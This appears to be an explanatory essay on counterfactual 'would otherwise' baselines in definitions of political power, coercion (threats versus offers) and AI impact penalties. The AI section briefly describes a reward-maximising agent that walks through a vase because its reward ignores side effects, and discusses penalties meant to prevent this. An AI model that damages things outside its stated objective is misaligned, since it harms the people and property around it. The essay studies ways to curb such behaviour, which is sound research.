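# The "would otherwise" baseline in definitions of power, coercion and AI impact

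## Why must a definition of power, coercion or impact say what would otherwise have happened?

A *baseline* is the comparison case, actual or hypothetical, against which someone measures an effect, a threat, an offer or a loss of power. Political scientists need one to say how much power a president has over a legislature. Philosophers and lawyers need one to tell threats from offers, and so to decide whether someone was coerced into signing a contract. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need one to train a machine to do its job without damaging the things around it. They all make claims about the difference that someone or something made, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

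A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe what it describes. The legislature votes once, after the president's speech, and we have to infer how it would have voted without the speech. There is usually more than one way to do this, so two people can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about whether anyone exercised power.

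### Two commands on a street

Much of political science starts from the definition of power in Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which measures one person's power over another by how far the first can make the second do things that he "would not otherwise do". Dahl called the first person A and the second B. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding all the drivers to keep to the right side of the road. They all do, as they would have anyway, and most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed power over them. He then imagined a policeman in the middle of an intersection where most cars ordinarily drive straight on. When the policeman orders the cars to turn, they turn, and it seems natural to say that he has power over the drivers.

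The drivers do what the command requires in both scenes, so obedience cannot distinguish the scenes. The difference is that the drivers on the corner would have kept right without the command, while the drivers at the intersection would have gone straight ahead.

Dahl's definition seems to settle the matter only because readers fill in the "otherwise" for themselves. Suppose a second officer is ready to take over the policeman's post. If the policeman stopped signalling and everything else stayed the same, the cars would drive straight on, so by this comparison he has power over them. But if he were absent, his replacement would give the same signals and the cars would still turn, which implies that he has no power. The definition does not specify which comparison to use.

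Dahl went on to put the definition into numbers. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ the probability that B responds that way if A does not. The amount of A's power, which Dahl wrote M after the German *Macht*, is

M = p₁ − p₂.

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after a televised appeal by the president and a 0.1 chance without one, the appeal gives the president a power of 0.3 over that vote. In Dahl's other example, a student named Jones has about a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 0.01, so Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by asking politely. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 0.99, which gives Dahl a power of 0.98.

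Even here the baseline is ambiguous, because Dahl describes the situation without the threat in two ways, once as "no action on my part" and once merely as not threatening Jones. The difference doesn't matter in his example, since the probability that Jones does what Dahl wants is 0.01 after either silence or a polite request. But if a polite request raised that probability to 0.50, the threat would have a power of 0.98 compared with silence and 0.49 compared with the request.

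M can also be negative. If a son would otherwise stay home, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, then the probability that he stays home is 0 with the request (p₁) and 1 without it (p₂). The father then has what Dahl called "negative power", whatever his intentions.

Brian Barry, a political theorist quoted in *power and luck* (2012), defines power as the ability to change outcomes, in the direction one desires, from what they would otherwise have been. He uses *luck* for the baseline, which is what the outcome would have been without one's intervention. By these definitions, the man on the street corner gets everything he commands through luck alone.

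Dahl and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, but they could not observe the baseline. Ideally, they would know how often the Senate passes a bill when a given senator works for it (p₁), works against it (p₂) or does nothing (p₃, the baseline). His power in support is then p₁ − p₃ and his power in opposition is p₃ − p₂. Adding the two cancels p₃ and leaves p₁ − p₂. This is convenient because the voting records contain votes for and against but do not show when a senator did nothing beforehand.

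Dahl saw a problem with this ranking. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way will rank at the top if he guesses well. Dahl called him a chameleon. The bills he votes for always pass and the bills he votes against always fail, so his score is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. The score is misleading because cancelling p₃, the chance that a bill passes without him, assumes that this chance is the same for the bills he supports and the bills he opposes. In fact, the bills he supports would have passed without him (1 − 1 = 0), and the bills he opposes would have failed without him (0 − 0 = 0). Dahl proposed counting such behaviour as doing nothing, but that requires records of what senators did before the vote, and he doubted that many exist.

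### Actual minus baseline

Dahl's M is one instance of a form that also fits coercion and AI:

effect = actual outcome − baseline outcome.

The outcome can be a probability, a person's welfare, the condition of a room or anything else that can vary by degree. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the baseline as well as on what happened. Suppose a town's reservoir holds 100 units of water on 1 January, when a new manager takes over. The year is dry, and on 31 December the reservoir holds 80. Compared with the level she inherited, her effect is 80 − 100 = −20. But if nobody had managed the reservoir, the drought would have brought it down to 60, and compared with that her effect is 80 − 60 = +20. Two town council members who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether to dismiss her or give her a bonus.

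The −20 comes from a comparison with January, which attributes the effect of the weather to the manager. The 100 is a measurement and the 60 only an estimate, but that is a poor reason to prefer the −20, because a precise number can still be the wrong one to subtract.

### Proposals, threats and offers

In the study of coercion, the outcome is usually how well things go for a person, Q, who has received a *proposal* from another person, P. In a proposal, P tells Q that P will do one thing if Q complies and another if Q does not. A *threat* is a proposal that makes non-compliance worse for Q than the baseline. An *offer* is a proposal that makes compliance better for Q than the baseline and leaves non-compliance no worse.

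P's words alone don't show whether he is making a threat or an offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, we compare what Q faces if she refuses with what normally happens. A passer-by who refuses the robber will be harmed, whereas people who keep their valuables normally are not, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a travel salesman gets no holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the salesman is only making an offer. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says more generally that identifying a threat requires identifying the hypothetical situation compared with which the person would be worse off.

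### Agents that act for reward

In the AI research relevant to this question, the influence comes from a program, the *agent*, that acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in a *state*, which is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

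The difficulty is that the agent has no reason to care about anything its designers left out of the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent whose task is to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. Such an agent walks through the vase. Its designers could add a rule about vases, but they cannot list everything in the world that it should leave alone. So they subtract a general *penalty* for changing things. At each step the agent receives

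r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and d is a measure of how far the new state sₜ₊₁ deviates from a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁. The number β sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

A penalty still lets an agent do damage when the benefit is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette, which no agent can make without breaking eggs. If the agent loses 5 points for breaking either the vase or the eggs, gains 1 for taking the short cut through the vase, and gains 50 for finishing the omelette, it will walk round the vase and break the eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would also save the vase, but it would stop the agent from making the omelette.

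The result depends on the choice of s′, the baseline state. Many proposals for it use a *noop* (short for "no operation"), the action of doing nothing for one time step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) defines the effect of an action a in state s as Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅), where Q is the expected future reward after an action (unrelated to the person Q above) and ∅ is inaction. This has the same form as Dahl's p₁ − p₂, with reward in place of probability.

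Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, apply the "would otherwise" baseline to an agent's performance over its whole lifetime. Their "baseline value" is the value the world attains, as judged by the agent's designer, if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as detrimental. They introduce it because theorists have tended to measure agents against the best achievable performance, and an agent can fall far short of the best while doing a great deal of good. In their model, the world keeps changing without the agent, and people may go on improving it.

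### Three decisions in every baseline

Anyone who defines a baseline must decide what to remove from the actual history, when the alternative history starts, and whether to predict that history or fill it with what ought to have happened. People often make these decisions without noticing, and each one can reverse the answer.

One way to set the baseline is to remove an act, a proposal or the influencer's presence. The figure of 60 for the reservoir came from removing the manager and leaving her post empty. But perhaps her deputy would have stepped in and finished the year at 90. In that case, hiring her rather than promoting him left the town 10 units worse off, although having a manager was far better than having none. AI researchers face the same choice. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that takes the noop, or "do nothing" action, at every step. They report that Armstrong and Levinstein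 instead define an agent's inaction as its never having been deployed. The two baselines can differ a good deal. A family that buys a cleaning robot may dismiss its cleaner, so the floor stays dirty if the robot does nothing, whereas the cleaner would still be at work if the family had never bought it.

The moment at which the alternative history begins matters because it determines whether that history includes the influencer's earlier acts. Suppose the manager spent the spring repairing leaks. If she had stopped work on 1 July, with the repairs in place, the reservoir would have ended the year at 85. Measured from January against an empty post, she added 20 units, but measured from July, she lost 5. Both figures are correct, and a council deciding whether to keep her on might well care more about the loss of 5. For AI agents, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the state at deployment,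 the state if the agent had done nothing since deployment, and the state if it had done nothing instead of its last action.

Using the state at deployment as the baseline requires no counterfactual, but it counts changes that the agent didn't cause. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands would count against an agent that never touched it. A baseline in which the agent has never acted does require a counterfactual, as *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of impact penalties, notes, because the agent is in fact switched on. Comparing people's situations before and after a proposal can also mislead. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they were the day before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew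 on this case to argue against taking the normal course of events as the baseline.

The baseline can be a *predicted baseline*, which is what would have happened without the influence, or a *moralized baseline*, which is what would have happened if the influencer had done what he was morally required to do. Dahl's p₂ and the state that follows a noop are both predictions. The literature on coercion leaves the choice open, partly because Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Both baselines give the same result for the robber, because passers-by who keep their wallets are not usually shot and morally should not be.

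When someone's usual conduct is itself wrong, a baseline predicted from that conduct gives a different result from a baseline of how they should have acted. Suppose the reservoir manager has been secretly selling 15 units of the town's water every year to a friend with a golf course, and next year she sells only 10. Compared with what her record predicts, she has left the town 5 units better off, but compared with what an honest manager would have done, she has taken 10 units from it.

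## What has to be taken away to find what someone would otherwise have done?

Ada chairs the board of a small charity and wants it to put up a new building. Ben, the treasurer, must decide whether to sign for the loan. At the board meeting, Ada makes a speech appealing to Ben's loyalty, after which there is a 0.9 chance that he signs. Her power over him, by Dahl's measure, is 0.9 minus the chance that he would have signed otherwise, and there are at least three ways to work out that chance.

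We could remove only the speech. Ada still sits at the head of the table, and Ben knows what she wants and would like to stay on good terms with her, so the chance is 0.7. We could remove Ada and leave her seat empty, in which case the chance falls to 0.2 because Ben dislikes debt. Or we could replace her speech with what a typical chair would have said. Suppose most chairs would have brought a repayment plan, which persuades a treasurer more than an appeal to loyalty does, so the chance is 0.95.

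| What we take away | Chance that Ben signs without it | Ada's power |
|---|---|---|
| Her speech | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Her presence | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Her speech, with a typical chair's speech in its place | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Which figure is useful depends on who is using it. Ada needs the 0.2 if she is deciding whether to give a speech. A board member who thinks she should leave the room before the vote will cite the 0.7, and a committee looking for the next chair may care most about the −0.05.

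The gap of 0.5 between the first two figures is influence that Ada has without doing anything at the meeting. We miss it if we remove only her acts, and it is probably largest for people whom others fear or like so much that they never need to ask. But if we remove someone's presence as well, we have to limit how far back we remove it. If Ada founded the charity and we take her out of its whole history, the charity would not exist and Ben would have no loan to refuse.

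The comparison with a typical person depends on which group that person is drawn from. A typical member of the public, lecturing a treasurer he has never met, would leave the chance at 0.2, so compared with him Ada has a power of 0.7. The comparison can also miss the power that comes with an office. If every chair could bring Ben to 0.9, no chair would have any power over him compared with the typical chair, even though he nearly always does what the chair wants.

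Lawyers sometimes take away a person's ability to make any threats, not just the threat in question. According to Elhauge's *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the law condemns a threat of otherwise lawful action only when the threat is "contrived", meaning that the person would not have taken the action if they had been unable to threaten it. Suppose a blackmailer has embarrassing photographs of someone. If he had not made this particular threat, he might still have published them to frighten his other victims into paying. If he had been unable to threaten anyone, he would have gained nothing by publishing them. Publication therefore looks like something the victim faced anyway if we remove only the one threat, but not if we remove the ability to threaten.

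### A second influencer standing ready

Bruno runs a bar, and a gang takes €500 a month from him. On the first of the month Aldo comes in and demands the money, and Bruno pays. If Aldo had stayed at home, Carlo would have come an hour later with the same demand. If the whole gang left Bruno alone, he would never pay.

If we remove Aldo's demand, Bruno still pays, but to Carlo instead. The chance that he pays is 1 with or without the demand, so Aldo's power over him is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing Carlo, who did nothing, also changes nothing, so his power is 0 too. Yet Bruno has lost €500 that he would have kept if neither man existed. If we remove both, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the two men together have complete power over the payment, though neither has any by himself. If Carlo turned up only eight times in ten, Aldo's power would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so by this test each collector has less power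 as the gang becomes more reliable.

One repair is to hold the backup's behavior fixed. Carlo in fact made no demand, so when we remove Aldo's demand, we stipulate that Carlo still makes none. Bruno then keeps his money, and Aldo's power is 1.

The drawback is that this comparison no longer describes what would otherwise have happened, because Carlo would have come. If a police officer arrests Aldo because his power is 1, Bruno will still be €500 poorer next month, so the simple test gives the right figure for her decision, 0. But a judge deciding whether Aldo extorted the money has little use for the fact that somebody else would have done it.

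The repair also needs a rule for what counts as a backup. Suppose Bruno closes the bar at six every evening, and at one minute to six Aldo shouts at him to close, and he does. If we freeze everything that had not yet happened, including Bruno's own decision to close, then Aldo counts as having made him do something he was about to do anyway. So we have to freeze Carlo but leave Bruno's habits in place. It is less clear whether to freeze Bruno's wife, who would have reminded him, or an alarm he set himself.

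The repaired figure is 1 whether there are fifty men in reserve or none, so it is the same for Aldo as for a lone extortionist whose arrest would free Bruno. It is probably most sensible to report both figures and say which is which.

Bruno would never pay of his own accord, but people often threaten those who would have complied anyway. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), David Baldwin uses "autonomous probability" for the chance that B does something unprompted. He argues that threats are most common where this probability is high, as when a government forbids murder and theft, because A has to do most when a threat fails and must be carried out, or when a promise succeeds and the reward must be delivered. Suppose that 98 people in 100 would not steal even if theft went unpunished, and that the threat of prison raises this to 99. The government then has one thief to punish, but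 it would have had 99 people to pay if it had promised a reward for honesty instead. The threat appears to succeed 99 times in 100, but its power by Dahl's measure is only 0.01, the amount by which it raises the probability that someone doesn't steal.

### Carrots, sticks and what B expected

Refusing a promise and refusing a threat can have the same opportunity cost, which is the value of what someone gives up by making a choice. If A promises B $100 for complying, B gives up $100 by refusing. If A threatens to take $100 from B for refusing, B gives up the same amount. We therefore can't use opportunity cost to distinguish the reward from the punishment. Baldwin argued that to tell them apart, we have to know how B had expected to end up.

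His baseline is the future position B expects when A starts trying to influence him, measured by the things B values. A reward makes B better off than this baseline, and a punishment makes him worse off. So a $100 bonus isn't a reward for a man who expected $200, and a $100 pay cut isn't a punishment for a man who expected to lose $200. Threatening to punch a man next week has no effect if he knows he will be executed before then.

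The moment at which the baseline is set matters because A's purpose is to change what B expects. Dahl had observed that a very large reward can work like a penalty, because once B expects the reward, refusing it means a loss. Baldwin objected that this measures penalties from a baseline set before A speaks and rewards from one set after. He also disagreed with the strategist Thomas Schelling, who had concluded that threats and promises were two aspects of a single tactic. Suppose an employer says that there will be no bonus tomorrow unless people work hard today. If he says it the day before the usual Christmas bonuses, he is threatening to take away money that his staff already count on. If he says it the day after, when they expect nothing more, he is promising them something extra.

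The distinction between threats and promises is worth making if B reacts to them differently. Baldwin hypothesized, but did not himself test, that threats tend to produce fear and resistance and leave B less willing to cooperate later or on other matters, while promises tend to produce hope and attraction. These hypotheses explain why Baldwin defined the baseline by what B expects, since B's reaction depends on what he thinks he is losing.

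### Yearly aid

B's expectations also change. Baldwin took the idea of the baseline from the sociologist Peter Blau, who argued in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) that people come to expect a regular reward, so stopping it becomes a punishment.

Suppose a rich country pays a poor one $100 million each year that the poor country votes with it at the United Nations, and nothing in other years. At first the poor country expects no aid. Each year it votes as asked and collects the money. Its expectation for the following year is the average of what it had expected and what it received.

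| Year | Aid expected ($m) | Voting as asked, compared with expectation | Refusing, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | +50 | −50 |
| 3 | 75 | +25 | −75 |
| 4 | 87.5 | +12.5 | −87.5 |
| 5 | 93.75 | +6.25 | −93.75 |

Every year the donor makes the same proposal and pays the same amount, and the difference between voting as asked and refusing is always $100 million. But the proposal is purely an offer in year 1 and almost purely a threat by year 5. According to Baldwin, Blau counted only punishments as power. On that view, the donor has no power over the vote in year 1 and a good deal in year 5, even though the donor has only kept paying in between.

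The process also works in reverse. If the poor country refuses in year 6 and gets nothing, its expectation falls from about 97 to about 48. Compared with what it expected, a second year without aid is then only half as bad as the first.

The averaging rule is an assumption made for the example, and a government that knew the aid would end after five years would have quite different expectations. A deeper difficulty is that Baldwin sets the baseline when the influence attempt begins, and the example leaves unclear when that is. If each vote is a new attempt, the table is right. If the donor is making one long attempt from year 1, the expected aid stays at 0 and the proposal is an offer throughout. Baldwin seems to favour the first reading, since he writes that "Today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat".

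### Expectations that are mistaken or manipulated

Suppose a widow is entitled to a pension of $1,000 a month, which will start automatically next month, but she has never heard of it. An official who controls the payments tells her that she will get $400 a month if she votes for his party and nothing if she doesn't. Compared with what she expected, voting for the party gains her $400 a month and refusing costs her nothing, so he has made her an offer. Compared with what would have happened without him, she loses $600 a month if she votes for it and $1,000 if she refuses.

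The opposite mistake is possible too. If a false rumour leads someone to expect $200, a stranger who hasn't heard the rumour and offers him $100 for a favour has threatened him without meaning to.

Baldwin could accept both results. He says that A may think he is using carrots while B sees sticks, and notes that many Americans see US foreign aid as a reward while many recipients do not. He also warns observers against substituting their own baseline for B's. This is good advice for predicting whether the widow will be grateful to the official, but bad advice for a court deciding whether he wronged her.

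The problem is worse if A created the expectation. Suppose the man who expects to lose $200 in pay heard a rumour that his employer started, and the employer never meant to cut more than $100. The employer now says that he will cut only $100 from anyone who works weekends. The man is relieved, and by the expectation baseline his employer has offered him a $100 reward, but only because the employer lied.

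Schelling's example of a man (A) who tips a boat until his companion (B) agrees to row is harder, because A harms B before he proposes anything. Suppose B values a dry trip without rowing at 100 and a trip in the tipping boat at 40, and rowing reduces the value of a trip by 10. If the baseline is the boat already tipping, B gains 50 by rowing (90 − 40) and loses nothing by refusing, so A is making an offer. If the baseline is the trip before A started tipping the boat, B loses 10 by rowing and 60 by refusing, so A is making a threat.

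Baldwin counts A's tipping of the boat as a punishment and A's proposal to stop as a promise of a reward. He appeals to common usage, which distinguishes offering to pull a thorn out of someone's foot from threatening to stick one in. But he also says that A tips the boat in order to make the later proposal attractive. If that is A's purpose, the influence attempt seems to begin with the tipping, and the proposal would then be a threat under Baldwin's own rule.

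We could try to fix the expectation baseline by asking what B would have expected if he had known the facts and A had not interfered. That resolves the cases of the widow and the rumour about pay. But it is another counterfactual, so we again have to decide how much of A's past conduct to remove.

### History, equality and prediction

Governments often attach conditions to benefits, and American courts have to decide when a condition illegitimately penalises people for using a constitutional right. They need a baseline that doesn't vary with what each recipient believed. Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, argues that courts should examine a pure threat as strictly as a direct penalty, and a pure offer less strictly. How strictly a court examines a condition then depends on the baseline, and the constitution may not specify which one to use. The law professor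 Alexander pointed out in introducing a symposium on the subject that a government is often free to run a programme or not, and nobody has a valid constitutional complaint either way.

Seth Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, distinguished three baselines with which to compare the citizen's position in such cases. The history baseline is what she had before, the equality baseline is what the government gives to people in a similar position, and the prediction baseline is what the government would have done if it had been unable to impose the condition.

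Suppose a city council gave a small theatre £5,000 last year. This year the council is giving every comparable theatre £12,000. This theatre will also get £12,000 if it drops a play that mocks the mayor, and £5,000 again if it doesn't. If the law had barred the council from setting this condition, the council would have closed the fund and paid nobody.

| Baseline | Amount | If the theatre drops the play | If it refuses | Verdict |
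|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | £5,000 | +£7,000 | £0 | Offer |
| Equality | £12,000 | £0 | −£7,000 | Threat |
| Prediction | £0 | +£12,000 | +£5,000 | Offer |

The historical baseline is the easiest of these to prove, because the council has last year's accounts. But under it every cut to an old benefit counts as a loss, while a government can attach any conditions it likes to a new one. The equality baseline shows when the council has singled out one theatre, provided we can agree on which theatres are comparable. The predictive baseline is the closest to Dahl's "would not otherwise do". It is also the hardest to establish, not least because the best witness is the council itself, which has every reason to say that it would have closed the fund.

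Baker writes in *Bargaining for Public Assistance* (1995) that commentators had traditionally compared a recipient's position with what it would be either if the benefit came without the condition or if the benefit did not exist. This is the same choice as the one between removing Ada's speech and removing Ada. In the theatre's case, removing the condition might leave £12,000, while removing the fund would leave nothing.

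Baker examined 23 Supreme Court decisions on public assistance from 1963 to 1989 and argues that the Court had in practice been comparing recipients with other people. On her account, the Court struck down a condition only if it made people who could not earn a living pay more to exercise a constitutional right than similar people who lived on their wages. For example, a condition would fail if it took $50 from a woman on benefits for attending a political meeting that her employed neighbour could attend for free.

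This rule fits the 23 cases well, but Baker derived it from them, so later ones are a better test. In one later case, two members of the Native American Church lost their jobs for taking peyote at a ceremony, and Oregon refused them unemployment benefits. The Court held that the Constitution did not protect their use of the drug, and upheld the refusal. Baker correctly counts this as consistent with her theory, but the case barely tests her baseline, because with no right at stake the Court never had to compare the two men with anyone.

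The Court came closer to applying the baseline of history in its ruling on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. The Act expanded Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and states that refused the expansion stood to lose the federal Medicaid money they already received. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* recounts that the Court struck down this provision for crossing the line between encouragement and coercion. Compared with the past, a state that refused would have lost money it already had, whereas it would have lost nothing if Congress had put only the new money at stake. The baseline of prediction is less clear, because Congress could have responded in different ways if it had been unable to tie the old funding to the expansion. It might have left the old funding alone, which makes the proposal a threat. Or it might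 have abolished the old programme and offered states a larger one to take or leave, in which case refusing the actual proposal would have left a state no worse off than it would otherwise have been.

*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) describes scores of such disputes now before American courts. They concern conditions imposed by the second Trump administration, and include challenges to executive orders that revoke law firms' government contracts or bar firms from getting them. If the baseline is history, a firm that loses a contract is worse off, but a firm that never had one loses nothing when the government bars it from getting one. If the baseline is equality, both firms are worse off, because their competitors can still bid.

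## When is a proposal a threat and when is it an offer?

Robert Nozick built the account of coercion in his 1969 essay by taking one from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré and repairing it, one counterexample at a time. As a 2026 teaching handout on Nozick reconstructs the result, P coerces Q into complying if and only if:

- P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q refuses, and knows that he is threatening this;
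- the consequence makes refusing substantially less attractive to Q than it would be without it;
- part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes refusing worse for Q;
- Q complies;
- part of Q's reason for complying is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely;
- Q knows that P has threatened him;
- Q would be worse off refusing and suffering the consequence than complying and escaping it.

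Several of these conditions exclude particular cases. Suppose a gunman shouts "One more step and you're dead!", and his hearer stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead. He meant to coerce her but hasn't, because she doesn't know he threatened her. He also hasn't coerced someone who isn't moved by the threat and stops only to avoid upsetting him. Nozick also describes a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You may well stop talking, but he hasn't coerced you, because speaking to someone who can't hear you leaves you no worse off than keeping quiet.

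The condition about P's reasons separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather keep it open, and has committed himself to closing it only to frighten them, he is threatening them. If he would close it after such a vote even if he had said nothing, and is simply telling them so, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who would close even if he had said nothing, but makes the announcement to influence the vote. Nozick's view of a similar case, in which a teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, suggests that this is a warning too, because the teacher isn't failing the student to make laziness less attractive.

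How much less attractive does refusing have to be? Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, writes the condition as

u(Q complies and avoids the harm) − u(Q refuses and suffers it) ≥ n,

where u is the value of an outcome to Q and n is a threshold. "Your money or your life" is far above the threshold. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" is below it, since most people would rather keep the money. When someone demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer, the difference is $1, and Zimmerman isn't sure whether that is coercion.

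But we can't use this formula to tell whether P made a threat. Someone who turns down a million dollars for an afternoon's work also ends up much worse off than if he had accepted. We need a baseline to distinguish the robber from the generous employer.

### The slave and the addict

Nozick's baseline is the "expected" course of events, which can mean either the normal course or the morally required one. He used two cases to show what happens when they differ.

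In one example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next morning's beating if the slave now performs a certain task. Suppose a beating is worth −50 to the slave, the task −10, and a morning with neither 0.

In the other case, a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he says he will sell it only if the addict also does something unpleasant. Suppose the addict values the dose at 100, the $20 at 20 and avoiding the task at 30. The usual deal is then worth 80 to him, the new one 50, and going without 0. Zimmerman supposes that the dealer morally ought not to sell drugs at all.

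| Case | Baseline | Value of baseline | If he does the task | If he refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | Normal course: the owner beats him | −50 | +40 | 0 | Offer |
| Slave | Moral course: the owner doesn't | 0 | −10 | −50 | Threat |
| Addict | Normal course: a dose for $20 | 80 | −30 | −80 | Threat |
| Addict | Moral course: no dose | 0 | +50 | 0 | Offer |

The slave owner's proposal is an offer if we always use the normal course as the baseline, and the dealer's is an offer if we always use the moral course. Nozick thought both proposals were threats. To get that result, he used whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have a morning without a beating than a normal morning (0 against −50), so we use the moral course. The addict would rather buy his dose as usual than get nothing (80 against 0), so we use the normal course.

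If Q's preferences follow the values in the table, this rule always picks the higher of the two baselines. A proposal is therefore a threat if refusing it would leave Q worse off than under at least one baseline, and an offer only if refusing it would leave Q no worse off than under either.

A proposal to an addict can still be an offer. In a companion case of Nozick's, the police have arrested the addict's usual dealer, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest says he will give the addict drugs for beating someone up. The proposal is vile, but it is an offer, because the addict would not have received drugs today in either the normal or the morally expected course of events.

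### Two numbers in the baseline

Zimmerman's dealer wants the $20 and the task done. In Nozick's original version, the dealer wants the addict to beat someone up instead of paying the $20, and Nozick said that this proposal contained both a threat and an offer. *Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) gives a test that explains how this is possible.

Stevens was criticising a test by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who compared both of Q's options with a single baseline, the value to Q of what would have happened without the proposal. This test fails for bad offers. If P offers Q a handful of beans for her cow, accepting would leave Q worse off than if P had said nothing, but P has still made her an offer. Stevens instead gave each option its own baseline, comparing complying under the proposal with doing the same thing unprompted, and refusing under the proposal with refusing when nobody has asked.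 Swapping the cow for beans is better for Q than giving it away for nothing, and keeping the cow is worth the same either way, so the proposal is an offer even though Q should turn it down.

Now take the dealer who gives up the $20, and suppose again that the disagreeable act makes the addict worse off by 30. If the addict beat someone up unprompted and then bought his dose as usual, he would end up with 100 − 20 − 30 = 50. Under the proposal he ends up with 100 − 30 = 70, so the dealer has made complying better by 20. He has also made refusing worse by 80. Stevens calls this mixture of a threat and an offer a "throffer". Zimmerman's dealer also wants the money, so complying stays at 50 while refusing becomes worse by 80, and his proposal is only a threat.

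Stevens's test removes only the proposal, so by that test the slave owner is making a pure offer. Without the proposal, if the slave did the task, the owner would still beat him in the morning, for a total of −60. With the proposal, doing the task is worth −10. Not doing it is worth −50 in both cases.

### Raising the price

Frankfurt's merchant raises his prices without threatening anyone, which is a problem for using the normal course of events as the baseline. The handout on Nozick makes the same complaint about the dealer, whose proposal could be described as an offer with changed terms.

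A defender of the normal course can answer part of this. Suppose a customer has always paid 10 lira for a loaf but would pay up to 25. Her baker now raises the price to 18. If another baker nearby still charges 10, she can refuse, buy there, and be as well off as before. Zimmerman says the seller's proposal in this situation is merely unattractive.

But if there is no other baker, buying the loaf is now worth 7 to her and refusing is worth 0. She loses 8 by buying and 15 by refusing, compared with the normal course, so both options leave her worse off, just as both of the addict's do (−30 and −80). Anyone who thinks that the dealer is making a threat and the baker isn't needs some other difference between them. Stevens thought that neither was making a threat, and conceded that this was awkward for his own test, under which any price rise by a monopolist is partly a threat.

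Frankfurt instead compared Q's situation with what it would have been without P's intervention. If the intervention leaves her worse off, P is making a threat, and if it leaves her better off, he is making an offer. The baker intervenes by selling bread. Without that, the customer has no bread, so she loses nothing by refusing, and his new price is an offer. The dealer's proposal is an offer for the same reason. The slave owner intervenes by beating the slave. Without the beating, the slave's morning is worth 0, so the owner's proposal is a threat. Frankfurt therefore reaches Nozick's verdict on the slave case without asking what the owner ought to do.

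Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on what we count as the intervention. If it is only the proposal, then subtracting it leaves the owner beating the slave as he does every morning, and his proposal is an offer again. Stevens reads Frankfurt as subtracting whatever the proposal says P will do, and uses two cases to show that this gives the wrong answer. In one, a parent tells a child that he won't get his pocket money if he keeps misbehaving. The parent's intervention is to hand over the money, and without it the child has none, so by subtraction the parent is making an offer, although the proposal seems to be a threat. In the other, a magistrate tells an offender that he won't be fined if he pleads guilty. Without the magistrate's intervention there is no fine, so by subtraction the magistrate is making a threat, but Stevens thinks he is making an offer.

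The pocket money example is a serious problem for plain subtraction. The magistrate example is harder to judge, because the magistrate and the slave owner each say they will withhold a harm in return for something they want. If the magistrate is making an offer and the slave owner a threat, the obvious difference is that the magistrate is entitled to impose the fine. Stevens avoids this conclusion by holding that both are making offers, though the slave owner's is coercive.

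### Having someone in your power

Frankfurt held that withholding a benefit is a threat when P has Q "in his power", which requires three things. Q must depend on P for the benefit, so that he can't readily get it elsewhere. Q must need it, either to prevent a serious decline in his welfare or to escape a condition he finds undesirable. And P must exploit this by demanding something unfair or improper in return. To illustrate dependence, Frankfurt describes a robber whose victim owns seven-league boots (recounted in the companion handout on Frankfurt). The victim can easily be miles away, so the robber doesn't have him in his power.

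The dealer is now making a threat, because the addict needs the drug, can't get it from anyone else and is being charged an unfair price. The baker is making a threat only if the same is true of his customer and the bread.

| Test | Slave | Addict | Customer of the only baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Moral course | Threat | Offer | Offer, if the baker owes her no bread |
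| Course the recipient prefers | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Subtraction | Threat | Offer | Offer |
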